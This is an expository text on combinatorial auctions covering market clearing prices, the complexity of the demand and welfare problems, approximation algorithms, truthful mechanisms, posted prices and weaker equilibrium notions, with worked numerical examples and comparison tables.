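The theorem implies that if the welfare problem for a class is harder than its demand problem, then some market in the class has no clearing prices. Harder here means that no polynomial-time method for the demand problem can be turned into one for the welfare problem. The simplest case is single-minded bidders, who each want one particular bundle. Such a bidder solves the demand problem by comparing the bundle's price with their value for it, but the welfare problem is set packing, which is NP-hard. So if P ≠ NP, some market of single-minded bidders has no clearing prices.

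The converse of the theorem is false. For bidders who want paths in a tree-shaped road network, both problems are easy, yet some of these markets have no clearing prices. A seller who can easily compute the best allocation still has to run the existence test.

### Many bidders with caps

The even-split argument is not enough to apply the theorem to budget-additive valuations, because it uses values with many digits, for which the demand problem is NP-hard too. To separate the two problems, we need markets in which the values are small but the welfare problem is still hard.

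A capped bidder's demand problem is easy to solve when the values are small whole numbers. For each total value up to the cap, a computer finds the cheapest bundle that reaches it, then picks the bundle whose value exceeds its price by the most. This takes roughly m steps for each unit of the cap.

The welfare problem is still hard because bin packing, the task of fitting items of given sizes into n bins of equal capacity, can be turned into it. Each bin becomes a bidder, each size becomes a value, and the capacity becomes the cap. Value above a bidder's cap is lost, so the highest possible welfare equals the sum of all the sizes exactly when the items fit into the bins. With the five items from before and three bidders capped at 7, the best allocation gives one bidder 6, another 5 and 2, and the third 3 and 4, and welfare is again 20.

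Bin packing is strongly NP-hard, meaning it stays NP-hard even when the sizes are small numbers. The list of sums that works for two bidders is impractical for many, because the computer has to track how much each bidder already has. For 20 identical bidders with a cap of 100, there are up to about 3 × 10²² combinations of these amounts, even ignoring which bidder is which.

Since the demand problem is easy and the welfare problem is NP-hard, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen conclude that if P ≠ NP, some market with budget-additive bidders has no clearing prices. The earlier market with the capped bidder and two unit-demand opponents is an example that doesn't depend on assuming P ≠ NP, because the opponents' valuations are also budget-additive. One opponent values a and b at 1 each with a cap of 1, and the other values only c.

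### Bidders who see only complements

The theorem also covers positive graphical valuations. A bidder with such a valuation has a non-negative value for each item and a non-negative bonus for each linked pair, and a bundle is worth the sum of the values and bonuses it contains. An item therefore adds at least as much value to a bundle as to any smaller bundle within it, and this remains true after we subtract item prices. Computers can maximize functions with this property in polynomial time, so the demand problem is easy.

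The welfare problem is NP-hard by a reduction from exact cover by 3-sets, the problem of deciding whether some of the given three-element sets cover every element exactly once. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen credit the reduction to Conitzer, Sandholm and Santi. In a simple version, the elements are the items, and each set becomes a bidder who gets a value of 1 for each pair of items from its set and nothing for a single item. A bidder who gets all three items has a value of 3, or 1 per item, while a bidder who gets only two has a value of 1, or 0.50 per item. The best welfare therefore equals the number of items exactly when an exact cover exists.

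So if P ≠ NP, some market with positive graphical valuations has no clearing prices. The three-pairs market is an example. Its valuations are positive graphical because each bidder has a bonus of 1 for one pair and no other value. Its links form a loop, so it doesn't contradict the guarantee for links that form a tree.

### Charging extra for groups of items

A pair-demand bidder values a bundle only as much as its best pair, just as a unit-demand bidder values it only as much as its best item. Item prices can always clear a market of unit-demand bidders, so a seller might hope that adding charges for pairs would clear a market of pair-demand bidders.

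Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen considered prices that are the same for all bidders. A bundle's price is the sum of its items' prices, plus a non-negative charge for each listed group of items that it contains. The list must be reasonably short, but the groups can have more than two items. In equilibrium, every bidder must get a bundle it likes best at these prices, and no other allocation may earn the seller more. With this second condition, the first welfare theorem still holds.

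Such an equilibrium would be a short proof that no allocation has higher welfare, and anyone could check it. They would check that each pair-demand bidder gets at least as much utility from its choice as from any pair of items or from buying nothing. With 40 items, there are only 780 pairs. They would also check that the seller's revenue equals the price of selling everything to one bidder, which is the most the seller could earn because that sale collects every charge.

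The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers a computer can check quickly when given a suitable proof. Deciding whether some allocation has welfare of at least w is NP-hard for pair-demand bidders. An allocation with that much welfare proves a "yes", and an equilibrium with less welfare would prove a "no". If every pair-demand market had an equilibrium of this kind, every problem in NP would also have short proofs for its "no" answers, so NP would equal coNP. Most complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ, in which case some pair-demand market has no such equilibrium. NP ≠ coNP is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, because P = NP would make all three classes equal.

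The three-pairs market is a concrete example that requires no assumption. An earlier calculation showed that with charges only for pairs, the seller's revenue and the bidders' utilities would have to add up to at least 1.50, although the best allocation is worth only 1. Adding a non-negative charge T for buying all three items raises that minimum to 1.50 + T, because the seller can collect T in full by selling everything to one bidder.

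Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen applied the same argument to the tables-and-chairs market with a third group of goods added, such as lamps, where goods from different groups are complements. If NP and coNP differ, charges for sets of items cannot support an equilibrium in every such market. A market with one table, one chair and one lamp already fails when three bidders each want a different pair.

### Why item prices are hard to replace

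Item prices are remarkably compact, since m numbers are always enough to support the best allocation among gross substitutes bidders. Economists have looked for slightly richer prices that would do the same for other valuations. Roughgarden lists three properties that a useful replacement should have:

1. It always has an equilibrium for the chosen class of valuations.
2. A computer can check quickly whether given prices and an allocation form an equilibrium.
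3. Some markets in the class have no clearing prices of the ordinary kind.

The first two properties give the welfare problem short proofs for both "yes" and "no" answers. Problems with this feature usually have polynomial-time algorithms, especially in combinatorial optimisation, so the welfare problem would probably have one too. But the third property means the configuration linear program sometimes has only fractional solutions, so the fast algorithm would have to do something this linear program cannot. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen knew of no natural class with such an algorithm, and they think this explains why nobody had found a useful replacement. Their argument is heuristic because it relies on what usually happens with problems of this type.

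They did construct one class that has such prices, but they call it "somewhat contrived". It has two bidders and two special items that a bidder may value only as a pair. Each such valuation satisfies gross substitutes if we treat the pair as a single item. This class includes the two-item market without clearing prices, in which bidder A wants only the pair.

A more natural example is a market in which every bidder wants one particular pair. Finding the best allocation is then a matching problem, which has fast algorithms even though the configuration program can have a gap. In the three-pairs market, suppose single items are free and any bundle of two or three items costs 1. One bidder buys its pair for 1, and the other two are content to buy nothing. The seller cannot earn more than 1, because selling two bundles at that price would take at least four items. This is an equilibrium with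 the same prices for everyone. The earlier impossibility result does not apply because adding a third item to a pair costs nothing extra, which the previous pricing rule could match only with a negative charge.

Edmonds's theory of matching gives similar prices for every market of this kind. They combine item prices with charges on certain groups that have an odd number of items. A bundle's price includes a group's charge once for every two items the bundle contains from that group. This example contradicts the claim that no natural class is known, but it fits the rest of the explanation. The prices come from a matching algorithm that can solve markets where the configuration program gives only fractional solutions.

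### What happens if the assumptions fail

The theorem doesn't identify a market that fails to clear. Roughgarden notes that hardness proofs usually suggest where to look for one, and a single explicit example makes any assumption unnecessary. For the classes above, small markets with three bidders were enough. In a class without a known example, the conclusion depends on P ≠ NP or on the stronger assumption about coNP.

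Neither assumption has been proved. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Lance Fortnow writes that he believes P ≠ NP but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by people or AI. If P equaled NP, the demand and welfare problems would both be easy for the classes discussed here, and comparing their difficulty would not rule out clearing prices, although the explicit markets would still have no clearing prices.

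An auctioneer also can't tell from NP-hardness how long a computation will take. To get more exact lower bounds, researchers often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that certain logic problems with n variables take time exponential in n. In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted it by finding an algorithm that takes less than exponential time. Bounds that depend on the hypothesis are no longer justified, but the NP-hardness results are unaffected because they never used it. The algorithm also doesn't help with practical problems. Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

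### Solving real auctions exactly

Hardness results describe the worst inputs of each size, and a real auction may be much easier to solve. As Fortnow points out, software can work well on the problems people care about even if P ≠ NP.

Exact solvers usually use branch and bound. The software first solves a linear program in which bidders can receive fractions of bundles, which gives an upper bound on welfare. If the solution contains fractions, the software picks a decision, such as whether a particular bid wins, and examines each option separately. It discards an option when the upper bound there is no higher than the welfare of the best whole-bundle allocation found so far. When no options are left, the best allocation found is optimal.

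In the three-pairs market, the upper bound is 1.50. All values are whole numbers, so the bound can be rounded down to 1, and the solver can stop as soon as it finds a whole-bundle allocation worth 1. With 20 separate copies of the market, the bound is 30 but the best welfare is 20, so rounding down no longer proves that the best allocation is optimal. The solver can add a constraint for each copy that at most one of its three overlapping bids can win. These constraints exclude no whole-bundle allocation and lower the bound to 20. Modern solvers look for such constraints, called cuts, automatically.

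How the auctioneer formulates the problem can matter as much as its size. Suppose there are 41 items and two bidders, each of whom values every item at 2, up to a total of 41. The best allocation gives 20 items to one bidder and 21 to the other, for a welfare of 40 + 41 = 81. A simple linear program that lets the bidders share single items gives an upper bound of 82, because each can get 20.5 items. If the solver only assigns items one at a time, this bound stays at 82 for every way of assigning the first 20 items, so the solver has to consider more than a million partial allocations before it can discard any. The configuration linear program gives 81 immediately, because the items are identical and the valuations satisfy gross substitutes.

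Solvers have handled large auctions, such as the Canadian sale of 318 licences with its specialised bidding language. Simulation studies also depend on exact solutions. Soumalias and colleagues needed the best allocation to report welfare as a percentage of the maximum, including in markets with 42 types of licence and 10 bidders.

These examples do not give a size below which every auction is easy to solve. In markets that clear, the bound from the configuration program equals the best welfare, so the solver can stop once it finds an allocation that matches the bound. Finding that allocation can still be hard, as in the market built from exact covers.

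## How close feasible methods come to the best allocation

When an auction is too large to solve exactly, the auctioneer can use a method that guarantees some fraction of the maximum welfare. A c-approximation guarantees at least 1/c of the maximum, so a factor of 2 means at least half. The guarantee holds even for the bidders on which the method does worst, and the method often does much better on typical bidders.

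The table lists the best approximation factors that protocols with polynomial communication achieve and the limits that no such protocol can beat. All rows except the gross substitutes row follow the summary by Qiu and colleagues. The factors and limits do not take incentives into account.

| Valuations | Best factor achieved | Limit | Share of the best welfare | Settled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Order √m | Order √m | Order 1/√m | Yes, up to a constant |
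| Subadditive | 2 | 2 | 50% | Yes |
| XOS | e/(e−1) ≈ 1.582 | e/(e−1) | 63.2% | Yes |
| Submodular | e/(e−1) − 0.00001 | 2e/(2e−1) ≈ 1.225 | Between 63.2% and 81.6% | No |
| Gross substitutes | 1 | 1 | 100% | Yes |

The XOS factor applies when there are many bidders. With n XOS bidders, the best share a protocol can guarantee is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is 75% for two bidders and 70.4% for three, and falls towards 63.2% as n grows. For subadditive bidders, an older upper limit of 1/2 + 1/(2n) left room for better guarantees when there are few bidders. The earlier result of Ezra and colleagues for two bidders ruled these out when there are many items.

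### Ranking bids by value and size

Suppose 100 single-minded bidders would each pay 1 for a different one of 100 items, and one more would pay 1.10 for all 100. If the auctioneer accepts bids in order of value, highest first, the bid for all 100 items wins and blocks the others, so welfare is 1.10 instead of 100. Ordering by value per item can fail just as badly. If the only bids are 1.10 for one item and 100 for all of them, the smaller bid wins and blocks the larger one, so welfare is again 1.10 instead of 100.

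Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham, in *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions*, found that the best compromise is to divide by the square root of the bundle's size:

1. Give each bid a score equal to its value divided by the square root of the number of items in its bundle.
2. Sort the bids from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Go down the list and accept every bid that does not overlap with a bid already accepted.

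This rule finds the best allocation in both examples. In the first, the large bid scores 1.10/10 = 0.11 and each small bid scores 1. In the second, the large bid scores 10 and the small one 1.10. But if the large bid in the first example were 10.10, it would score 1.01 and win, and welfare would be about a tenth of the best possible.

The loss is at most a factor of √m. Every bid in the best allocation either wins or overlaps with a winning bid whose score is at least as high. A winner with value a and w items can block at most w bids from the best allocation, because those bids do not overlap and each contains one of the winner's items. If their sizes are w₁, w₂ and so on, their total value is at most (a/√w)(√w₁ + √w₂ + …). The sum of square roots has at most w terms and the sizes total at most m, so it is at most √(wm). The blocked bids are therefore worth at most a√m in total, and summing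 over all winners gives the factor of √m. NP-hardness rules out a much better factor for any polynomial-time method.

The rule extends to general valuations. In each round, every remaining bidder names the bundle of unsold items that gives it the highest score, and the bidder with the highest score takes its bundle and leaves. By taking one bundle, a winner can now also block the bundle it would get in the best allocation, which raises the factor to at most √(2m). Naming a bundle takes m bits, so communication stays polynomial, but a bidder may have to search through exponentially many bundles to find the one to name.

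### Giving out items one at a time

When bidders have submodular valuations, a method from Lehmann and colleagues finds an allocation whose total value is within a constant factor of the best. The auctioneer takes the items in any order and gives each one to the bidder whose current bundle gains the most value from it. This needs only value queries, one for each pair of item and bidder.

The order in which items are assigned can affect welfare. Suppose bidder 1 values a alone, b alone, or both together at 1.10, while bidder 2 values a at 1 and has no use for b. If a comes first, it goes to bidder 1, and b then adds nothing for anyone, so welfare is 1.10. If b comes first, it goes to bidder 1 and a goes to bidder 2, which raises welfare to 2.10.

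The method always achieves at least half of the best welfare. Let Sᵢ be the bundle that bidder i ends up with, and let pⱼ be the value that item j added when the auctioneer gave it out. These amounts add up to the method's welfare, W. For every bidder i and bundle T,

vᵢ(T) ≤ vᵢ(Sᵢ ∪ T) ≤ vᵢ(Sᵢ) + p(T).

The first inequality holds because extra items never lower a bundle's value. For the second, we add to Sᵢ the items of T that it lacks, one at a time. By submodularity, each item j adds no more than it would have added to the smaller bundle that bidder i held when the auctioneer gave out j. That amount was at most pⱼ, because j went to the bidder for whom it added the most.

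Let T be bidder i's bundle in the best allocation. Adding the inequalities for all bidders gives the best welfare on the left. On the right, the values vᵢ(Sᵢ) add up to W, and the amounts p(T) add up to at most W because the bundles are disjoint. The best welfare is therefore at most 2W.

The inequality is also the main constraint of the dual linear program, with vᵢ(Sᵢ) as bidder i's utility and pⱼ as the price of item j, so 2W is an upper bound on the best fractional welfare too. With submodular bidders, allocating fractions of bundles can therefore at most double the best welfare possible with whole bundles.

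### Rounding the linear program

For XOS bidders, the auctioneer can solve the configuration linear program and turn its fractional solution into whole bundles. Feige (2007), in *On Maximizing Welfare when Utility Functions are Subadditive*, showed that this achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the fractional welfare, and credits Dobzinski and Schapira with an earlier, similar result. The method has four steps:

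1. Solve the linear program with demand queries.
2. For each bidder i, draw one bundle at random, choosing S with probability xᵢ(S).
3. When several bidders draw the same item, pick one of them at random to keep it.
4. Give each bidder the items it keeps.

The odds in step 3 affect how often a bidder keeps an item it draws. Suppose bidder 1 draws an item with probability q and bidder 2 draws it with probability 1 − q. If a fair coin settled every conflict and q were tiny, bidder 1 would lose the item almost half the times it drew it. If bidder 1 instead wins a conflict with probability 1 − q and bidder 2 with probability q, a bidder who draws the item loses it with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 1/4. With n bidders, suitable odds give each bidder at least a 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ chance of keeping any item it draws.

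An XOS valuation is the maximum of a set of additive valuations. One of these gives the drawn bundle its full value, and the items the bidder keeps are worth at least their total under that additive valuation. So if the bidder keeps each item with probability at least r, the expected value of the items it keeps is at least r times the value of the drawn bundle, even if it tends to lose items together.

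In the earlier market with the capped bidder and two unit-demand opponents, the best fractional allocation is worth 2 to the capped bidder, 1 to bidder 2 and 0.50 to bidder 3, or 3.50 in total. Two bidders have equal shares of each item, so a fair coin can settle conflicts, and a bidder who draws an item keeps it with probability 3/4. The expected welfare is 1.50 + 0.75 + 0.375 = 2.625, which is 3/4 of 3.50. The best allocation of whole items is worth 3, and the auctioneer can get closer to it by repeating the draw and keeping the best result.

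Subadditive bidders can lose more of their value in step 3. In the opening section's example, any one item is worth 2, any two are worth 3 and all three are worth 5. A bidder who draws all three and loses one at random keeps each item with probability 2/3, but keeps only 3/5 of the value. Feige found a different rounding method that guarantees subadditive bidders half of the fractional welfare.

### When bidders can only report values

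The linear program relies on demand queries, which are NP-hard to answer even for a submodular bidder, as Assadi, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Separating the Communication Complexity of Truthful and Non-Truthful Combinatorial Auctions*. If the auctioneer can ask only value queries, the approximation factors for most valuation classes get much worse.

| Valuations | Best factor with value queries | Best factor with demand queries |
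|---|---|---|
| General | Order m/log m | Order √m |
| Subadditive | Order √(m/log m) | 2 |
| XOS | Order √(m/log m) | e/(e−1) |
| Submodular | e/(e−1) | Slightly below e/(e−1) |
| Gross substitutes | 1 | 1 |

For bidders with submodular valuations, no polynomial-time method using value queries can improve on an approximation factor of e/(e−1) unless P = NP. Demand queries allow a tiny improvement, shown in the earlier table.

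For subadditive bidders, *Approximation Algorithms for Combinatorial Auctions with Complement-Free Bidders* gives a method that comes within a factor of order √m of the best overall allocation. The auctioneer finds the best allocation that either sells everything to one bidder or gives each bidder at most one item. To see why this works, call a bidder large if it gets at least √m items in the best overall allocation.

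In the best allocation of m items, at most √m bidders are large, meaning that they each receive at least √m items. If the large bidders account for at least half of the best welfare, one of them accounts for at least 1/(2√m) of it, and selling everything to that bidder achieves at least as much. Otherwise the small bidders account for at least half. Each of them receives fewer than √m items, so by subadditivity one of those items alone is worth at least 1/√m of the bundle's value to that bidder. Giving each small bidder just that item therefore also achieves at least 1/(2√m) of the best welfare.

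*Settling the Communication Complexity of VCG-based Mechanisms for all Approximation Guarantees* (Qiu and Weinberg, 2024) improved the approximation factor to order √(m/log m), which matches the limit for deterministic methods with value queries.

### Adding bidders with short valuations

An auction can include both bidders with complicated valuations and bidders who want one particular package. Qiu and colleagues call a bidder succinct if its valuation is short enough to state in full, as a single-minded bidder's is. If every bidder were succinct, communication would be no obstacle because they could all report their valuations. But adding succinct bidders to a large auction raises the limiting approximation factor from 2 to 3 for subadditive bidders and from e/(e−1) to 2 for XOS bidders.

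The proof for XOS bidders arranges the items in a grid, with one row for each XOS bidder and one column for each single-minded bidder. A single-minded bidder wants every item in its column. An XOS bidder wants items only from its own row and has a private list of sets of columns. Its value is proportional to the largest number of items it gets from the columns in any one set on its list.

In a grid of four rows and six columns, each single-minded bidder would pay 1/6 for its column. Each XOS bidder lists one pair of columns and values each of its two items there at 1/8. If all four XOS bidders list columns 5 and 6, the auctioneer can give them those columns and sell the other four to the single-minded bidders, for a welfare of 1 + 4/6 ≈ 1.67. If they instead list the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and {1, 3}, giving them every item they want would use all six columns. The best allocation gives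 them only columns 1 and 3 and sells the other four to the single-minded bidders, for a welfare of 1/2 + 4/6 ≈ 1.17.

Each set contains a small fraction ε of the grid's columns, and each list is exponentially long. If one set is on every list, the best welfare is 2 − ε. If no set is on more than one list, the XOS bidders' welfare is roughly proportional to the share of columns they receive, so any gain for them lowers the single-minded bidders' welfare by about as much, and the total stays near 1. The ratio between the best welfare in the two cases approaches 2 in a large grid, and telling the cases apart takes exponential communication.

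The XOS bidders never compete with one another, since each wants items from a different row. The single-minded bidders create the difficulty by making it worthwhile for the XOS bidders to share columns.

The proof needs very many bidders because it sets ε to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of XOS bidders. With a million of them, the two welfare levels are 1.99 and about 1.03, a ratio of 1.93. With 1,000, the ratio is only about 1.45, which is below the ordinary XOS limit. A separate argument for small auctions raises the limit by at least 0.001 for two or more XOS bidders, and to at least 2.06 for three or more subadditive bidders.

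The construction for the factor of 3 puts many items in each column, and the subadditive bidders compete for them. Within a column, finding an allocation that gives these bidders much more than half of their best welfare takes exponential communication. The subadditive bidders could contribute 2 in total and the single-minded bidders almost 1, but a protocol with polynomial communication cannot guarantee a total welfare much above 1. Each subadditive bidder gets value from only a few columns, so serving only a few of them in each column might make the problem easier. Qiu and colleagues therefore had to prove that the problem stays hard for small groups of subadditive bidders.

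A simple method matches the limit of 3. The auctioneer finds the best allocation among the succinct bidders alone and a 2-approximation among the subadditive bidders alone, then chooses the better of the two. If the succinct bidders account for at least a third of the best welfare, the best allocation among them achieves at least a third. If they account for less, the subadditive bidders account for more than two-thirds, and the 2-approximation achieves at least half of that, which is more than a third.

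With XOS bidders, this method would give a factor of about 2.58, but changing the rounding reduces it to 2. A single-minded bidder gets nothing from part of its bundle, so the auctioneer treats all the succinct bidders as one combined bidder and flips a single coin to decide whether it keeps everything it draws or nothing. The auctioneer then considers the XOS bidders one by one. The probability that an earlier bidder has taken a given item is half the probability that it drew the item. The drawing probabilities for each item add up to at most 1 across all bidders, so the item is still free at least half the time. Each XOS bidder can therefore also have a 1/2 chance of keeping any item it draws.

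### Payments that keep bidders honest

The VCG rule makes bidders truthful when the auctioneer finds the exact best allocation, but it may not when the allocation is only approximate. Suppose bidder 1 offers 10 for a, bidder 2 offers 14 for a and b together, and bidder 3 offers 3 for b. The square-root rule scores these bids at 10, 9.90 and 3, so bidders 1 and 3 win. Without bidder 1, bidder 2 would win. Under the VCG formula, bidder 1 therefore pays 14 − 3 = 11, more than the 10 that a is worth to it.

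Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham instead charge each winner the lowest amount it could have bid and still won, which is about 9.90 here. With these payments, a single-minded bidder always does best by bidding truthfully.

No payments make the item-by-item method truthful for submodular bidders. In an example from Lehmann and colleagues, bidder 1 values a at 10, b at 6 and both at 11, and the auctioneer gives out a before b. If bidder 2 values a at 11, b at 10 and both at 18, it wins both items. If it values them at 9, 10 and 19, it wins only b. Bidder 2 has no reason to misreport the first set of values as the second only if the pair costs at most 8 more than b alone. It has no reason to misreport the second set as the first only if the pair costs at least 9 more.

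A deterministic mechanism can avoid this problem by considering only a short list of allocations, finding the best one on the list exactly and charging VCG payments. For example, it can choose between selling everything to one bidder and giving each bidder at most one item. For general valuations, Qiu and Weinberg use many different groupings of the m items into about log m packages, and give each bidder only packages from a single grouping. With 1,024 items in 10 packages, a grouping allows only 1,024 bundles.

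### What truthfulness costs

The next table compares the best factors with polynomial communication. Entries that contain m are orders of growth.

| Valuations | Ignoring incentives | Deterministic and truthful | Randomised and truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | √m | m/log m | √m |
| Subadditive | 2 | √(m/log m) | A power of log log m |
| XOS | e/(e−1) | √(m/log m) | log log m |
| Submodular | Slightly below e/(e−1) | √(m/log m) | log log m |
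| Gross substitutes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For deterministic mechanisms, the gap is close to a factor of √m in every row except the last. These gaps are for the best mechanisms found so far. Qiu and Weinberg proved that mechanisms that apply VCG to a restricted list cannot do much better, but other kinds of truthful mechanism might.

Researchers have proved in only a few cases that truthful mechanisms do worse than protocols that ignore incentives. Assadi and colleagues found the first such gap, for two XOS bidders. With polynomial communication, a protocol that ignores incentives can guarantee 75% of the best welfare, but a deterministic truthful mechanism cannot guarantee more than 3/4 − 1/240, or about 74.6%.

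*Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (Ron, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) finds a larger gap for three bidders who are each either subadditive or single-minded. Truthful deterministic mechanisms can guarantee at most 36.6% of the best welfare, compared with 50% for other protocols. Suppose two subadditive bidders could reach a welfare of 1 together, but a protocol with polynomial communication finds an allocation worth only half of that. The mechanism must set a price p for the bundle that the third, single-minded bidder wants.

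- If the single-minded bidder's value is just above p, it buys. The remaining items may be worth nothing to the other two, so welfare can be as low as p when the best is 1.
- If its value is just below p, it does not buy. The other two reach only 1/2, but the best welfare may be 1 + p, because the remaining items might have been enough for them.

The guarantee is at most the smaller of p and 1/(2 + 2p). The two are equal when p is about 0.366, and any other price lowers this bound. The full proof must also hide the bundle and the other bidders' values so that the mechanism cannot distinguish the cases.

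This gap extends to auctions in which the number of bidders grows like log m, but not to auctions with many more bidders. The truthful limit of 36.6% corresponds to a factor of about 2.73, and Qiu and colleagues showed that with many bidders of these two kinds, even protocols that need not be truthful cannot achieve a factor better than 3. For the standard classes with many bidders, nobody has proved that truthfulness requires more communication.

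For submodular bidders and value queries alone, deterministic truthful mechanisms provably cannot achieve an approximation ratio better than order √(m/log m), while methods that ignore incentives achieve e/(e−1).

### A stricter standard, and random prices

All these results use a weaker standard of truthfulness than the one that requires truth-telling to be best whatever the other bidders do. Qiu (2026) proved in *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* that the stricter standard can make the approximation much worse for deterministic mechanisms that never pay bidders or charge them more than their bids. With polynomial communication, their approximation factor must grow at least like (m/log m)^(1/7) for gross substitutes, (m/log m)^(1/5) for XOS and m/log m for general valuations.

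The gross substitutes result is the most striking, because VCG finds the best allocation for these bidders under the weaker standard. The bound grows slowly, however, and less than doubles when the number of items rises from 10,000 to a million. The bound for general valuations is tight, because Qiu and Weinberg's mechanism also meets the stricter standard.

Posted prices also meet the stricter standard. Buyers arrive one at a time, and each buys the bundle it likes best from what is left. Buyers have no reason to lie, because their reports cannot change the prices they face. In *Improved Combinatorial Auctions with and without Samples*, Rubinstein and Singla (2026) achieve a factor of order log log m for XOS bidders by taking buyers in random order and choosing at random between item prices and a single price for everything. The previous best was (log log m)². Since log log m grows far more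 slowly than Qiu's bound for deterministic mechanisms, randomness provably helps under the stricter standard.

Information about buyers' likely values helps even more. Suppose a seller has one item and buyers with independent random values, and sets a price t equal to half the expected highest value. If the item sells with probability q, expected revenue is qt. Each buyer finds the item unsold with probability at least 1 − q, and the highest value exceeds t by at least t on average, so the buyers' total expected utility is at least (1 − q)t. Expected welfare is the sum of revenue and utility, so it is at least t, half the expected welfare of the best allocation.

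Feldman, Gravin and Lucier extended this guarantee of one half to XOS buyers and many items, for sellers who know the distributions of buyers' valuations. Rubinstein and Singla come arbitrarily close to one half when the seller has only samples from each buyer's distribution and knows the order in which buyers arrive. They aim to set prices so that each item sells about half the time. For any fixed accuracy, the number of samples they need grows only like log log m.

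## Weaker equilibria for markets without clearing prices

When a market has no clearing prices, a seller can still post prices, but those prices cannot satisfy every condition of a Walrasian equilibrium. Researchers have proposed several weaker equilibria, each relaxing a different condition.

| Equilibrium | What it gives up | Exists for | Share of the best welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial Walrasian | Bidders can buy only packages that the seller has fixed, and some items may stay unsold | All valuations | At least half in some equilibrium |
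| Conditional | Bidders cannot drop or swap items | XOS valuations | At least half in every equilibrium |
| Endowed, with factor 2 | Bidders count the value of what they hold twice | Submodular valuations | At least half in every equilibrium |
| Regret | Bidders may miss some utility | All valuations, if the permitted total is large enough | All of it when total regret is lowest |

Two earlier markets help compare these weaker equilibria. In the two-item market, bidder A would pay 3 for the pair and nothing for one item, and bidder B would pay 2 for either. In the three-bidder market, bidder 1 values a, b and c at 1, 1 and 2, up to a total of 2. Bidder 2 would pay 1 for a or b, and bidder 3 would pay 1 for c. In both markets, the best welfare is 3 and the best fractional welfare is 3.5.

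### Letting items stay unsold

The simplest change is to let items stay unsold at positive prices while every bidder still gets a demanded bundle. High enough prices always achieve this, but welfare can be very low. In the two-item market, A cannot get the pair at any item prices, so only B can buy, and welfare is at most 2.

Feldman and colleagues show that the welfare loss can grow in proportion to the number of items. Suppose one bidder would pay 100 for 100 items together and another would pay 1.10 for any one of them. The first bidder buys only if the prices total at most 100, but then at least one item costs 1 or less, and the second bidder wants it. The seller can therefore achieve a welfare of at most 1.10, although giving the first bidder all the items would achieve 100.

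The same thing can happen with XOS bidders. Suppose there are 100 items. Bidder 1 values one or two items at 1 and any larger number k at k/2, while bidder 2 would pay 0.499 for any one item. The best allocation gives everything to bidder 1, for a welfare of 50. To keep bidder 2 from buying, every item must cost at least 0.499, so any 99 of them cost at least 49.40 together. But once bidder 1 has one item, the other 99 add only 49 to its value, so it would rather drop them. Feldman and colleagues prove that at most two items can be sold in this market at any item prices, which limits welfare to 1.499.

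### Selling only fixed packages

Setting a separate price for each bidder and bundle can always clear the market, but may require exponentially many prices. Feldman and colleagues propose the combinatorial Walrasian equilibrium, which uses far fewer. The seller first groups the items into packages, possibly holding some items back, and sets one price for each package. Every bidder must then receive a set of packages it likes best at those prices.

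In the two-item market, the seller can sell both items as a package at any price from 2 to 3. A buys the package and B is content to buy nothing. In the three-bidder market, the seller can package items a and b and charge 1 for the package and 1 for c. Bidder 1 buys the package, bidder 3 buys c, and bidder 2 is indifferent. Both markets reach their maximum welfare of 3.

This type of equilibrium exists for any valuations, because the seller can put everything in one package and sell it to the bidder who values it most. With n bidders, that may secure only 1/n of the best welfare. The useful result is that some choice of packages always secures at least half of the best welfare, and a price-raising procedure finds it:

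1. Start with any allocation. Make each bidder's bundle a package, priced at half its value to that bidder, and put all the bidders in a queue.
2. Take a bidder from the queue and ask which packages it likes best at current prices.
3. If it wants several packages, merge them permanently into one, priced at their sum, and give it to the bidder. Anyone who held one of them rejoins the queue.
4. If it wants one package, give it that package. If someone else holds it, first raise the price until one of the two no longer wants it.
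5. Stop when the queue is empty.

If the procedure starts from the best allocation in the two-item market, the package of both items costs 1.50. Both bidders want it, so the price rises until B drops out at 2.

To see why at least half of the starting welfare survives, we can split the final welfare into the bidders' payments and utilities. Let Yⱼ be bidder j's starting bundle. If Yⱼ ends up in a package that someone bought, the payment for that package includes at least vⱼ(Yⱼ)/2, because prices never fall. Otherwise, nobody ever held Yⱼ, because a held package can only pass to another bidder, so its price is still vⱼ(Yⱼ)/2. Bidder j could buy it for a utility of vⱼ(Yⱼ)/2, so the packages j prefers must give it at least that much. Summing over all bidders gives at least half of the starting welfare, apart from a small error due to the size of the price steps.

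Feldman and colleagues remove this error by jumping to the next price at which some bidder's demand changes. Their version runs in polynomial time if bidders can answer demand queries about packages. An auctioneer who starts with an allocation worth 60% of the maximum possible welfare is guaranteed to end with at least 30% of that maximum.

No choice of packages can guarantee more than two-thirds of the best welfare. Suppose three bidders compete for three items, and each would pay 1 for its own item or 2.10 for the other two together, with nothing extra for all three. The best allocation gives each bidder its own item, for a welfare of 3. But a fractional allocation that gives each bidder half of its pair has a welfare of 3.15, so no prices clear the market when the items are sold separately. If the seller merges two items or leaves one unsold, welfare is at most 2.10, or 70% of the best.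 As the value of a pair falls towards 2, this share falls towards two-thirds.

Holding items back is important for the guarantee. Feldman and colleagues report that if the seller must sell everything, the loss can grow like log m, even with subadditive bidders. There is also always an equilibrium whose revenue is at least a fraction of order 1/log n of the best welfare.

The main drawback of packaging is that the seller has to know the bidders' values well enough to choose the packages. Packaging also removes options that bidders may care about. For example, B would pay 2 for a single item, but the seller no longer offers one.

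### Bidders who cannot drop or swap items

Fu, Kleinberg and Lavi (2012), in *Conditional equilibrium outcomes via ascending price processes with applications to combinatorial auctions*, keep a price on each item and ask less of the bidders' choices. In a conditional equilibrium,

- every bidder's bundle is worth at least its price;
- no bidder would gain by adding more items to its bundle;
- every unsold item has price zero.

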